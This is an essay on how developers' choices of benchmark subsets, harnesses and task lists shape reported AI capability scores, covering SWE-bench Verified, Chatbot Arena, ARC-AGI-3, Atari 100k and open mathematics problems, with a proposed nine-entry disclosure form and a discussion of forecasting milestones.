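SWE-bench Verified is a suite of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and an agent solves one by changing the code so that a set of tests passes. In *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%, but only on 477 of the problems, because solutions to the other 23 would not run on its own computers. A footnote gives a score of 52.1% with those 23 counted as failures. If GPT-4.1 had solved all 23, its score would have been 56.7%.

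This is a good way to report an omission, because readers learn the reason and the worst case. The missing problems still matter when two models' scores are close. OpenAI later reported 74.9% for GPT-5, again on 477 problems, while Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500. GPT-5's score on the full set could be anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, so we can't tell from the published figures which model solved more. Even on the full set, a difference of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.

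Some evaluators apply the stricter rule from the start. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, which ranks AI systems on puzzle-like tests, counts a task as incorrect if the model fails to produce a full output, according to its notes.

The 500 problems are also a selection from a larger suite, the original SWE-bench. Software developers reviewed 1,699 of its problems for OpenAI and rejected about 68%, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests could fail a correct solution. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original suite and 33.2% on the reviewed one. Much of this increase is probably a fair correction, since an agent gets no credit for a correct solution that the tests reject. But programmers often get vague requests, so the reviewed suite may overstate how well an agent would handle ordinary requests.

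Developers can also leave out an entire test suite. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI published no result for its GPT-6 Astra model on GDPval, the company's own test of professional work. Readers therefore can't use GDPval to compare Astra with earlier models, though the omission doesn't mean that Astra did badly.

The choice of benchmarks in a table can decide which model ranks first. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led the overall index from the research group Epoch AI with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A company could truthfully report that its model ranks first by showing only the group of benchmarks on which it leads.

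### One published score from 27 variants

Selection can happen before a model has a public score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. They found that a few companies could privately test many variants of a model and publish only one variant's score. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

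If all 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. If the variants differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real, but the public benefits only if the company releases that variant. Meta's published score was for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversation and took second place. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the arena tested it.

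Chatbot Arena measures voters' preferences, not how an agent performs in an environment, but the same arithmetic applies if a developer tries 27 prompts or harnesses on a set of agent tasks and reports the best result.

### Maps and memory in Pokémon

In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a long role-playing game from the 1990s. Anthropic had earlier shown Claude 3.7 Sonnet winning three of the eight badges in *Pokémon Red*, which is nearly the same game. Joel Zhang, the independent engineer who built Gemini's harness, warned against using these results to compare the models, because the two had different tools and received different information.

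Zhang's harness read the game's memory and gave Gemini a text map of the areas it had explored. Gemini could also call on separate copies of the model to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. Claude had basic notes, screenshots, and commands for pressing buttons and moving around.

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives the length of two complete runs. The first took 813 hours, and Zhang was still changing the harness during it. The second used a fixed harness and took about 406 hours. The better harness probably accounts for some of the improvement, but with only one run of each kind, luck could also account for some. Neither run included a comparison without the map, so the map's contribution can't be estimated.

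This evidence comes from two runs of one game. It was a demonstration in Patterson and colleagues' sense, and an impressive one, since finishing the game takes many thousands of correct decisions. It is poor evidence about other games, because code that extracts a map from the memory of *Pokémon Blue* won't work in a game that stores its map differently. Go-Explore's hand-written code for *Montezuma's Revenge* had the same limitation.

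### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The effect of a harness is much clearer in ARC-AGI-3, a suite of new turn-based games from ARC Prize. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize adjusted the difficulty by testing the games on people, and people can solve all of them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. These are Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort:

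| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score. People usually compare it with 62.7%, but these are the best scores from each column and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap is between 36 and 60 points. More reasoning helped a lot with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the adapter, perhaps because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to redo much of it. A maximum-effort test also cost less with the adapter, about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

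The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. Nothing in ARC Prize's description of the adapter suggests that it contains maps, rules or hints for these games. The adapter keeps the model's earlier reasoning available, which would help with almost any long task. Both the higher and lower scores measure the model combined with a harness, and someone who uses Astra with its memory intact will get performance closer to the higher score. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

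A later set of scores shows how much the ranking can depend on this choice. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these figures from December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads by 11 points under the common harness. The other two models gained 30 and 48 points from their adapters, but the comparison includes no adapter score for Fable, so it would be a mistake to rank the models by their highest available scores, which would put Fable last.

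This kind of sensitivity appears in robotics as well as in puzzle games. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks by supervising a pretrained controller. In the RoboColiseum simulator, researchers removed parts of the harness one at a time. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the complete system put a block into a box in all four layouts of one test, but succeeded in only two without a record of earlier actions. In both failures, the robot picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. Four layouts is a very small sample, but this repetition is consistent with the missing record causing the failures.

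Changing the harness often moves all the scores without changing their order much, as Ndzomga found across eight suites. This is only a tendency, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. When one model's score changes by 30 points and another's by 48, comparing scores across harnesses is unsafe, even if most rankings would stay the same.

### Tasks that a program can grade

A suite needs some way to decide whether the agent succeeded. The easiest way is to check with a program, so designers tend to leave out tasks without a clear right answer before anyone tests a model. Ndzomga had results for nine suites from one large evaluation project but excluded two, one covering scientific data analysis and the other covering work as a general assistant, because they did not record a plain success or failure for each task. The exclusion was reasonable because his method requires such records, but it removed two kinds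 of work from the comparison.

Epoch AI's *Open Problems* applies a similar rule to mathematics. Its problems are all unsolved, but a purpose-built program must be able to check any proposed solution. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. A computer can check such a grid in moments. Many famous conjectures don't fit this format because their solutions would be long arguments rather than objects that a program can check.

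Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, makes more problems eligible, but only after somebody has translated the proof into Lean. When OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, 42% came with a complete Lean version. A table limited to those would have left out about 216 results.

The direction of the bias probably varies. In this case the filter would have made the model look less productive than it was. For everyday work, the filter more likely makes models look more capable than they are, because developers can also use automatic grading to train a model on thousands of similar tasks. Training a model on tasks such as calming an angry customer or choosing which experiment to run is much harder. Automatically graded software tasks also provide much of the evidence for forecasts based on the length of task an agent can finish, such as those by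 the evaluator METR.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

An outside organisation can prevent several of these problems by choosing the tasks and running the tests itself. In ARC-AGI-3, the developer can't drop an awkward game or give its model a map prepared in advance. The scores above come from what ARC Prize calls a semi-private set of games, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers during a test.

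The organiser's decisions still matter. People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, so the target population is puzzles within human reach, and the perfect human record is partly a result of ARC Prize's design. Budget limits can also exclude models. According to its notes before Astra's release, the leaderboard showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Every Astra run in the table above cost more than $17,000, so strictly applying that limit would have excluded them all.

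Organisers also replace a suite once models have mastered it. According to Faisal, the best score in the contest for the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24% to 91% in a year, and ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027. The fourth version will test whether models can invent new ideas, an ability the organisers think they still lack. A model could score low on it despite near-perfect scores on the previous three.

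The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which supplied most of Ndzomga's data, is an outside project that tests agents on existing suites, so developers cannot choose which results to leave out. Ndzomga puts its cost at about $40,000 for nine suites, even though the organisers used at most two harnesses per suite and ran each combination of model and harness only once. Because of the single runs, individual scores depend a fair amount on luck. By comparison, the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of command-line tasks, had agents with 23 different harnesses and five attempts at every task.

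Another safeguard is to publish the tasks before anyone has results. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians did this with First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. The Sociable (2026) reports that OpenAI released its attempts and considered at least five of them likely to be correct. Because the problems were already public, everyone knew the score was out of ten, and OpenAI could not quietly replace the problems its models had failed to solve. Ten problems are still too few for a precise success rate.

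### How many problems did the model try?

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each of which had seen no progress on its main result for at least a decade. The company put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them, so readers couldn't calculate Astra's success rate.

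These results were remarkable however many problems the model tried, because no earlier model had shown the ability to solve even one. But without knowing that number, it is hard to estimate the model's chances of solving another open problem. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that it had solved at most 1–5% of those it tried, which would mean at least 200 attempts.

In October, OpenAI released a much larger set of results. This time, OpenAI promised statistics on the number of problems attempted, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model tried 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, or 9.3%. Of those 372, it fully solved 63% and proved special cases in another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or 5.9% of the problems it tried.

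A rate of 5.9% is very high for major open problems, most of which specialists had failed to solve for years, even if it looks small next to a list of 372 results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, so longer attempts might solve some of the remaining problems. One of the most important results in the release, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure.

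Reporting the total number of problems removes the doubt about unreported failures, but OpenAI still chose the 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. Nobody can tell from these rates whether the model did better or worse the second time without knowing how the two lists compare in difficulty.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, took the opposite approach and began with the problems instead of the results. He ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. The answer was 32 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

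This selection rule does not depend on what AI is good at, so the result is much harder to dismiss as a list of favourable cases. Papers from the last six months could raise the ranks of newly solved problems, but they can't add much to mentions built up over decades. djbinder also checked whether AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

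djbinder's 32% covers what the whole field had achieved, with many models and repeated attempts at the best-known problems, while OpenAI's 5.9% covers one model working through a long list. Famous problems also attract more effort, so 32% may be too high for less famous ones. A third list, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), fits with this. It uses language models to rank problems by importance, and OpenAI's October release included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500, or 18%.

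ProofAtlas keeps problems from earlier editions available with their original ranks after somebody solves them. This matters a lot for measuring progress, because if the compilers replaced each solved problem with an open one, the current list would always consist almost entirely of problems that models had failed to solve, even if they were solving hundreds a year.

### Sixty-one episodes out of a hundred

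Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is a good example from outside mathematics of a test with a complete denominator. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, a model practised in five scenes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, such as another melody to play or another shelf to reach.

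The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra's overall score was 71.0 out of 100, higher than its success rate because unfinished tasks could earn partial credit. Either number would be a fair summary, as long as models are compared on the same one.

The results for individual tasks were far from 61%. Astra was perfect on the toy piano, the abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor, and every model completed the walking task every time. No model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine. In 90 attempts across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack.

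With the full list, a reader can calculate how a more selective report would have changed Astra's success rate. Leaving out laundry and the dishwasher would have raised it to at least 70%. Leaving out the four tasks that Astra always completed would have lowered it to 35%. Both reports would contain only correct results, and either omission could be reasonably justified, for example as dropping tasks that no model can do or tasks that no longer separate the best models.

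Because the results vary so much between tasks, the 61% is also only a rough guide to household and industrial work in general. If the ten tasks were a random sample of such work, the standard error would be at least 11 percentage points. But Artificial Analysis designed them to cover four groups of skills, so the true error is probably larger.

Tests with other tasks give a different picture of the same abilities. In Ember-0, run by the robotics company XDOF, models control a real robot with two arms. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, averaged over 16 tasks with 30 attempts each, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. In RoboColiseum, the four language models all did better than a specialised robot controller at following instructions and understanding space, but worse at general handling, such as opening doors and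 pouring. Whether general models appear to have overtaken specialised ones therefore depends on which of these categories a results table includes.

One of the Ember-0 tasks was unfolding a T-shirt. Models had failed all 143 valid attempts before GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. Under Ndzomga's 30–70% rule, XDOF would have removed this task and missed the improvement. A reader who knew only the laundry results from the simulated humanoid would have concluded that Astra could not handle cloth at all.

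## What a report should disclose

A reader who sees only a table of scores for ten environments can't tell whether the researchers ran ten or thirty, or when they chose those ten. The researchers know both and can report them with almost no effort. The form below follows the order in which researchers make these decisions, so they can fill in the first four entries before they have any results.

### A form with nine entries

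1. Target population: all the environments that the claim covers, such as the 57 usual Atari games.
2. Eligible environments: the full list from which the authors chose, and any filters they used to make it.
3. Selection rule: how they chose from that list, in enough detail for someone else to arrive at the same environments, and the date on which they fixed the choice.
4. Tuning environments: every environment they used to design the agent or choose its hyperparameters, and whether any of them reappear in the test.
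5. Environments run: every environment on which they tried the method, including those they dropped, with a reason for each.
6. Version and settings: the software version, the time limit, the rules for ending an episode and, for a language-model agent, the harness.
7. Results: the score on each environment, the number of runs and the spread between them.
8. Failures: environments where the agent did no better than random play, and runs that crashed or never learned.
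9. Cost limits: how much computing the project used, and which experiments the authors shortened or skipped to save money.

The third entry needs a date because anyone can write a sensible rule after seeing the results. The fifth entry shows which excluded games the authors tried and which they never tried. An exclusion that limits the main claim should also appear in the abstract.

### The form filled in for SimPLe

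SimPLe is the agent whose 26 test games became Atari 100k. Kaiser and colleagues disclosed a great deal about it, but some of the entries still have gaps:

| Entry | What the paper discloses | What a reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | "A suite of Atari games" | Which games the conclusions cover beyond the 26 |
| Eligible environments | No list | The list they started from |
| Selection rule | Non-random results with SimPLe or Rainbow in 100,000 interactions | A threshold for "non-random", and a date |
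| Tuning environments | Pong for Rainbow; the test games for comparing versions of SimPLe | Results on games that played no part in the design |
| Environments run | Scores for 36 games, in an appendix | Why each of the other ten was dropped, and whether the group ran any more |
| Version and settings | Screen size, four frames per action, 102,400 interactions; sticky actions only in a side experiment | The time limit, and whether losing a life ends an episode |
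| Results | Mean, standard deviation, median and best of five runs per game | Very little |
| Failures | Bank Heist, and what went wrong in several other games | Any failures outside the 36 games |
| Cost limits | The speed of the learned model; shorter training in most comparisons | The total computing time |

The appendix lets readers measure how much the selection mattered. Ten of its 36 games are missing from the Atari 100k list: Asteroids, Atlantis, Beam Rider, Bowling, Fishing Derby, Gravitar, Ice Hockey, Name This Game, River Raid and Yars' Revenge. SimPLe's mean human-normalised score was about 4% on these ten games and about 33% on the other 26. Including the ten lowers its mean to about 25% and its median from about 13% to 6%.

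Later papers report a mean of 44.3% for SimPLe on the 26 games, well above 33%. The difference seems to come from a second selection, between two versions of SimPLe listed in the appendix. One version's model of the game trained for longer than the other's. On Krull, the version with longer training scored 2,205 points and the other scored 4,540. Taking the better of the two on every game gives a mean of about 44%, which no single configuration achieved.

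The stated rule also doesn't quite reproduce the list. On River Raid, Rainbow averaged 1,904 points with a standard deviation of 44, while random play scored 1,451, yet the game is among the ten dropped. Private Eye stayed in, although SimPLe averaged 35 points and Rainbow 42, both too close to the random score of 27 to distinguish from luck. Perhaps the group fixed the list using earlier results and left it alone, which would have been sensible, but readers can't check this without a date. Nor was every dropped game a complete failure. On Atlantis, SimPLe got 36% of the way from random play to the human score, though its runs varied enormously.

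A smaller problem is in the tuning entry, where Kaiser and colleagues list 8,000 as the best value for one of Rainbow's hyperparameters on Pong, but the highest value they say they tried is 4,000. Anyone repeating the search would have to guess whether the best value or the list of values tried is wrong.

"Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari" gives a good example of how to report failures. In one failed Freeway experiment, the agent moved the chicken to the second lane and left it there until a car hit it. The paper suggests that the agent had stopped exploring too early, so its model of the game never became good enough to learn from. In Atlantis and Battle Zone, the model tended to leave out bullets because they were so small. Unlike a low score alone, these details help a reader guess which other games might cause trouble.

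The entry on computing time lets readers roughly estimate how long a run would take. The learned model needed about 32 milliseconds to produce a frame, 80 times as long as the real emulator. At that speed, the 15.2 million imagined interactions in one run would take more than five days, not counting the time to train the model. The group might not have wanted to run every Atari game five times for this reason.

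### What the older standards ask about environments

The Atari protocol that Machado and colleagues proposed covers the fourth, sixth and seventh entries well. Researchers who follow it tune on separate games, use sticky actions, and report the average score over the last 100 episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. A group that can run only 10 million frames can still compare its agent with published results. Machado and colleagues followed the protocol on 60 games and released the full learning curves. But the protocol doesn't cover disclosure of games that researchers ran and left out, so it works best when they run the whole suite.

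General checklists for machine learning focus on whether someone else could repeat the experiment. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes how the NeurIPS conference introduced one in 2019, along with a code submission policy and a challenge to reproduce papers. The checklist covers details such as random seeds, hyperparameter searches and hardware. An author could report all of these accurately for five games without disclosing that the agent was also tested on a sixth.

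The longer checklist that NeurIPS later attached to its papers comes closer. Under its guidelines, authors should consider whether they tested on only a few datasets, and should say whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed experiments they left out. Readers would learn from an honest answer that unreported runs exist, but not which environments those runs used.

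Dehghani and colleagues wrote their nine questions for reviewers and conference organisers, not authors. One is whether a reviewer who demands another benchmark has any reason beyond its being a "must-have". Another is whether a reviewer who criticises poor results on some tasks has explained why those tasks matter. None is about whether authors dropped tasks, but the questions could reduce omissions, because authors have less reason to hide a bad result if reviewers don't automatically punish it.

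Voelcker and colleagues go further, asking researchers to explain why they chose a benchmark and how its features affect the algorithm, such as how early termination affected the skills that DIAYN learned. They admit that the field lacks the vocabulary for this, since labels such as "legged robot" give little information about what makes a task hard. They would prefer quantities that researchers can calculate for any environment, and mention the "effective horizon", a measure of how difficult an Atari game is to explore. Such measures would make the selection rule much easier to check, because "we chose the ten games with the longest effective horizon" leaves less room for judgement than "we chose ten challenging games".

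### Newer standards for language-model agents

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) addresses the choice of tasks most directly. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began with two published SWE-bench Verified scores that differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they knew that the harnesses differed but not which score to cite. Their disclosure scheme requires authors to state which tasks they ran, even if they ran the full set. They use the term "silent subsetting" for presenting results on part of a benchmark as if they covered all of it, or without explaining how that part was chosen. They suggest that the usual motive is cost, since the original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks.

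One study scored 12 well-known benchmark papers on how well they reported five things, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each: the benchmark and subset, the harness, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four older papers on simpler language-model tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. One person did all the scoring, and some of the marks are debatable. For example, the SWE-bench paper got zero for its harness, even though it tested models directly and had no agent harness to describe.

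Several other proposals from 2026 cover different parts of the form:

- *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the most detail on settings, including time limits, memory, retries and the rule for stopping.
- *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) asks for repeated trials, costs, the severity of failures and how often people intervened. It also separates tasks that an agent attempted from those it completed and those that somebody outside verified. Its six requirements don't include how the authors chose the tasks.
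- *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to register a reporting plan before they have results, and to keep complete logs of their runs, including failures and retries.

The last of these would do the most to prevent selection on the outcome, because a reader could compare the plan with the logs.

A complete list of tasks isn't much help if the tasks are faulty. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned nothing succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of those tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted doing nothing as the right response. Reporting a trivial agent's score next to the real one, as Atari researchers do with random play, would expose this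 kind of problem with little effort.

### Do checklists change what researchers do?

There seems to be no study of whether a checklist makes authors report more of the environments they dropped. NeurIPS introduced its checklist, code policy and reproducibility challenge together, so a before-and-after comparison couldn't show whether the checklist itself improved reporting in general.

The best evidence that checklists help is about building benchmarks. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, it reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement. They also assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found limitations in how all ten reported results. But they had written the checklist themselves and wanted it to work. An author rushing through it to meet a deadline will probably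 benefit less.

Recommendations alone have had a modest effect on Atari research. Few groups returned to separate tuning and test games after Machado and colleagues asked them to. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, argues that a developer's statement doesn't verify anything, and that a program should be able to check disclosures and an outsider should be able to score them. For the form above, the training software could automatically write a file listing every run. An author would then have to delete an entry to hide a failure, instead of just not mentioning it.

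### When one evaluation costs $110,000

The main objection to stricter standards is cost. Aitchison and colleagues estimated that Agent57 needs 375 hours of computing per game. One run on all 57 games would cost $110,352 at standard cloud prices, or $30,673 on cheaper machines that the provider can interrupt. Both estimates are low because they leave out tuning and tests of the agent's separate components. Agent57's designers averaged their results over six runs, which would cost about $660,000 at the standard price.

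Even six runs may be too few. In *Position*, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small environments to learn how the scores varied. They then drew small samples of these runs to imitate what a paper might report. With all environments weighted equally, the usual 95% confidence intervals were trustworthy only with at least 100 runs per algorithm and environment. With 100 runs, the average interval was still 0.15 wide, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. For Agent57, 100 runs per game would cost about $11 million.

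They also tried a weighting designed so that no algorithm could come first just because the weights suited it. This offers some protection against a mix of environments within the suite that happens to favor one algorithm, but it widened the intervals to 0.183, and finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more.

These numbers are for ranking several algorithms, some of them nearly equal. Fewer runs are needed to show that one algorithm is much better than the others, and adding environments also reduced the uncertainty. Still, Jordan and colleagues make a strong case that the three or five runs in a typical paper are too few to rank algorithms that perform similarly.

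They propose that researchers spend more effort on what they call scientific testing, which means controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Their example uses a simulated building with four rooms and two goals, a small reward ten steps away and a larger one 17 steps away. They compared agents that receive a bonus for novelty with agents that restart from rarely visited places, much as Go-Explore does. They measured how far each agent's estimates of future reward were from the best achievable values across the whole building, rather than which agent scored higher. Restarting improved behaviour over a larger area, although none of the agents got close to the best values. In their survey of NeurIPS 2022 papers, 35% already included some experiment of this kind.

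A controlled experiment like this is a good use of a small budget, and it can explain why a method fails, which a benchmark score can't. It doesn't replace evidence of generality, because an experiment in four rooms can't show how many Atari games an agent will learn. Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks to check that an idea works outside the controlled experiment, but would base weaker claims on them.

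### Cheaper ways to support a claim

Cost is a good reason to run fewer environments, but filling in the disclosure form adds little expense. Moghadasi and Ghaderi designed their scheme so that an outsider could score a paper in about an hour, and a paper's own authors should need less time because they already know the answers.

The easiest way to handle a limited budget is to narrow the claim. Without any extra runs, Kaiser and colleagues could have accurately written that SimPLe learns quickly on games that at least one of two programs can begin to learn in two hours. But narrow claims attract less attention, and readers may broaden them when they cite the paper.

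Testing on a representative subset of games saves money while still supporting a broader claim. Running Agent57 on the five games of Atari-5 would cost about $9,700, and the predicted median of 1,817% is within 8% of the true 1,975%. Aitchison and colleagues also provide three other games for tuning (Assault, Ms. Pac-Man and Yars' Revenge), so researchers don't have to tune on the test games. They advise comparing Atari-5 scores only with other Atari-5 scores, since the predictions can be consistently too high or too low. Atari-5 is a good option for comparing agents by their median, as long as the claim doesn't include hard exploration.

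For language-model agents, *ParEvalLayer* (2026) proposes a rule for stopping an evaluation early. Depending on the results so far, the evaluator reports a comparison, runs more tasks, or draws no conclusion. The third option is valuable because a group that has run out of money will otherwise be tempted to report whatever it has.

Faster simulators help in some fields. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) runs its environments on graphics processors and reports that evaluation takes much less time. Faster simulators help less on Atari, where training takes most of the time.

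Sharing raw results divides the work of running experiments among many groups. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) is a shared collection of tracked reinforcement learning experiments. A group that downloads another group's runs can use its own compute for its new method, and readers can recalculate averages for any subset of games. The runs being compared must have matching settings, though, and readers still can't see runs that nobody uploaded.

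### Registering the list in advance

Authors can also publish the first four entries of the form before they test anything. Unlike a registered report, this needs no agreement with a journal. A dated file in a public repository is enough, and it could be as short as this: "We tuned on the ALE's five original training games. We will test on ten games drawn at random from the other 52 of the usual 57, and report all ten with five runs each."

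At Agent57's prices, one run on each of ten games would cost about $19,400. The average over ten randomly drawn games would typically differ from the average over all 52 by about 0.28 standard deviations. That is too imprecise to compare agents with similar scores, but precise enough to detect an agent that fails on half the games.

Researchers can still change their plans after registering them. If a game has a bug, they can replace it and record the date and the reason. They can also run any exploratory experiments, as long as they label them and keep them out of the main average.

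Registering the list of test games in advance can't prevent every kind of selection. A group could test 20 games privately and then register the ten best, or register several lists and mention only the one with the best results. Even an honest group may pick games it knows will suit its method. Drawing the games at random prevents most of this, as long as nobody can repeat the draw until an easy list comes up. The group could name a public lottery draw on a future date and use the winning numbers to pick the games.

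## What selected environments do to forecasts of general capability

Forecasters mostly rely on results from tests that nobody registered in advance. They can treat a result as a milestone, such as AI first beating people at every Atari game. They can also use it as a point on a trend, or as evidence about a whole class of tasks, such as everything AI researchers do. The selection of environments can affect all three uses, and a bias that barely matters for one may make another unreliable.

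### Atari games as milestones

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when they expected various tasks to become feasible. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge" within 8.8 years, or by about 2025. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) puts the 2016 respondents' 50% date in late 2033, probably because it combined their answers differently. Both dates were too late, since the 2022 paper counts the milestone as met in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57.

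A strict judge could still call the milestone unmet because it covers all Atari games. Agent57 passed the human score on the usual 57, but the console has more than 500. Measured success also depends on the threshold. The survey gives DQN's success rate against professional testers as 47% of games, while DQN's designers reported 59% for the same games because they set the threshold at 75% of the tester's score.

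It is less clear whether AI has achieved another task in the survey, beating human novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play. EfficientZero beat a practised tester, who should be a stronger opponent than a novice, on 14 of 26 games. But it trained on two hours of play, and the 26 games leave out many hard ones.

Agent57's early arrival is weak evidence that experts underestimate AI in general. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, the 2016 respondents' forecasts implied that about 3.9 milestones would be met by January 2022, with a 95% interval from one to seven. Only two were met, Atari and poker. Citing only the Atari forecast to show that experts are too cautious is selecting on the outcome. Later forecasts about mathematics do support the claim that experts are too cautious. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023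 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast for solving long-standing problems such as a Millennium Prize problem was 27 years. By December 2026, djbinder had counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems resolved in six months.

Forecasts for specific tasks and for general ability can also shift by different amounts. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% dates for 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the 50% date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why the 2047 and 2116 dates are so far apart, but the gap suggests that forecasters should be wary of using progress on a few named tasks to predict when general AI will arrive.

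### A definition that includes Montezuma's Revenge

Metaculus (2023), a forecasting website, has a question about when the first "weakly general" AI will become publicly known. A single system has to pass several tests, including a Turing test, the mathematics part of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where it must learn from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. A hundred hours is 21.6 million frames, about a ninetieth of what RND used in its main results.

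If a forecasting question requires a system to pass several tests, it resolves when the system passes the last one, so adding a test can delay that date but can't bring it forward. If a system had an independent 80% chance of passing each of three tests by some year, it would have a 51% chance of passing all three. The same progress probably helps with several tests, so the actual chance would be between 51% and 80%.

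A test can also delay a question's resolution because nobody attempts it. Metaculus requires a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers. In their survey, Grace and colleagues instead asked when one of the best-resourced labs could do a task within a year if it chose to. A game that no lab cares about could therefore count as feasible in the survey for years while the Metaculus question stays open.

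The prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records that, when it opened, Metaculus forecasters expected weak AGI on 18 October 2025. One bettor gave Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single system as reasons to bet against it. On a related Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), 61 forecasters gave a median date of January 2026 for an AI learning the game in under 30 minutes.

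Both dates have passed, and language models can now complete software tasks that take people many hours. A Turing test, a school exam and an Atari game hardly measure that ability. If no such model had been shown to play the Atari game, that would be poor evidence that these models lack general ability, and passing all the tests would be equally poor evidence that a system could do most jobs.

### Errors in level and errors in trend

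Let a(t) be an agent's true average score over the target population at time t, and b(t) the bias from selection. The reported score is then

r(t) = a(t) + b(t)

and its growth between two dates is the true growth plus any change in the bias. If the bias is constant, the reported level is wrong but the growth is right. If the bias changes, the growth is wrong too.

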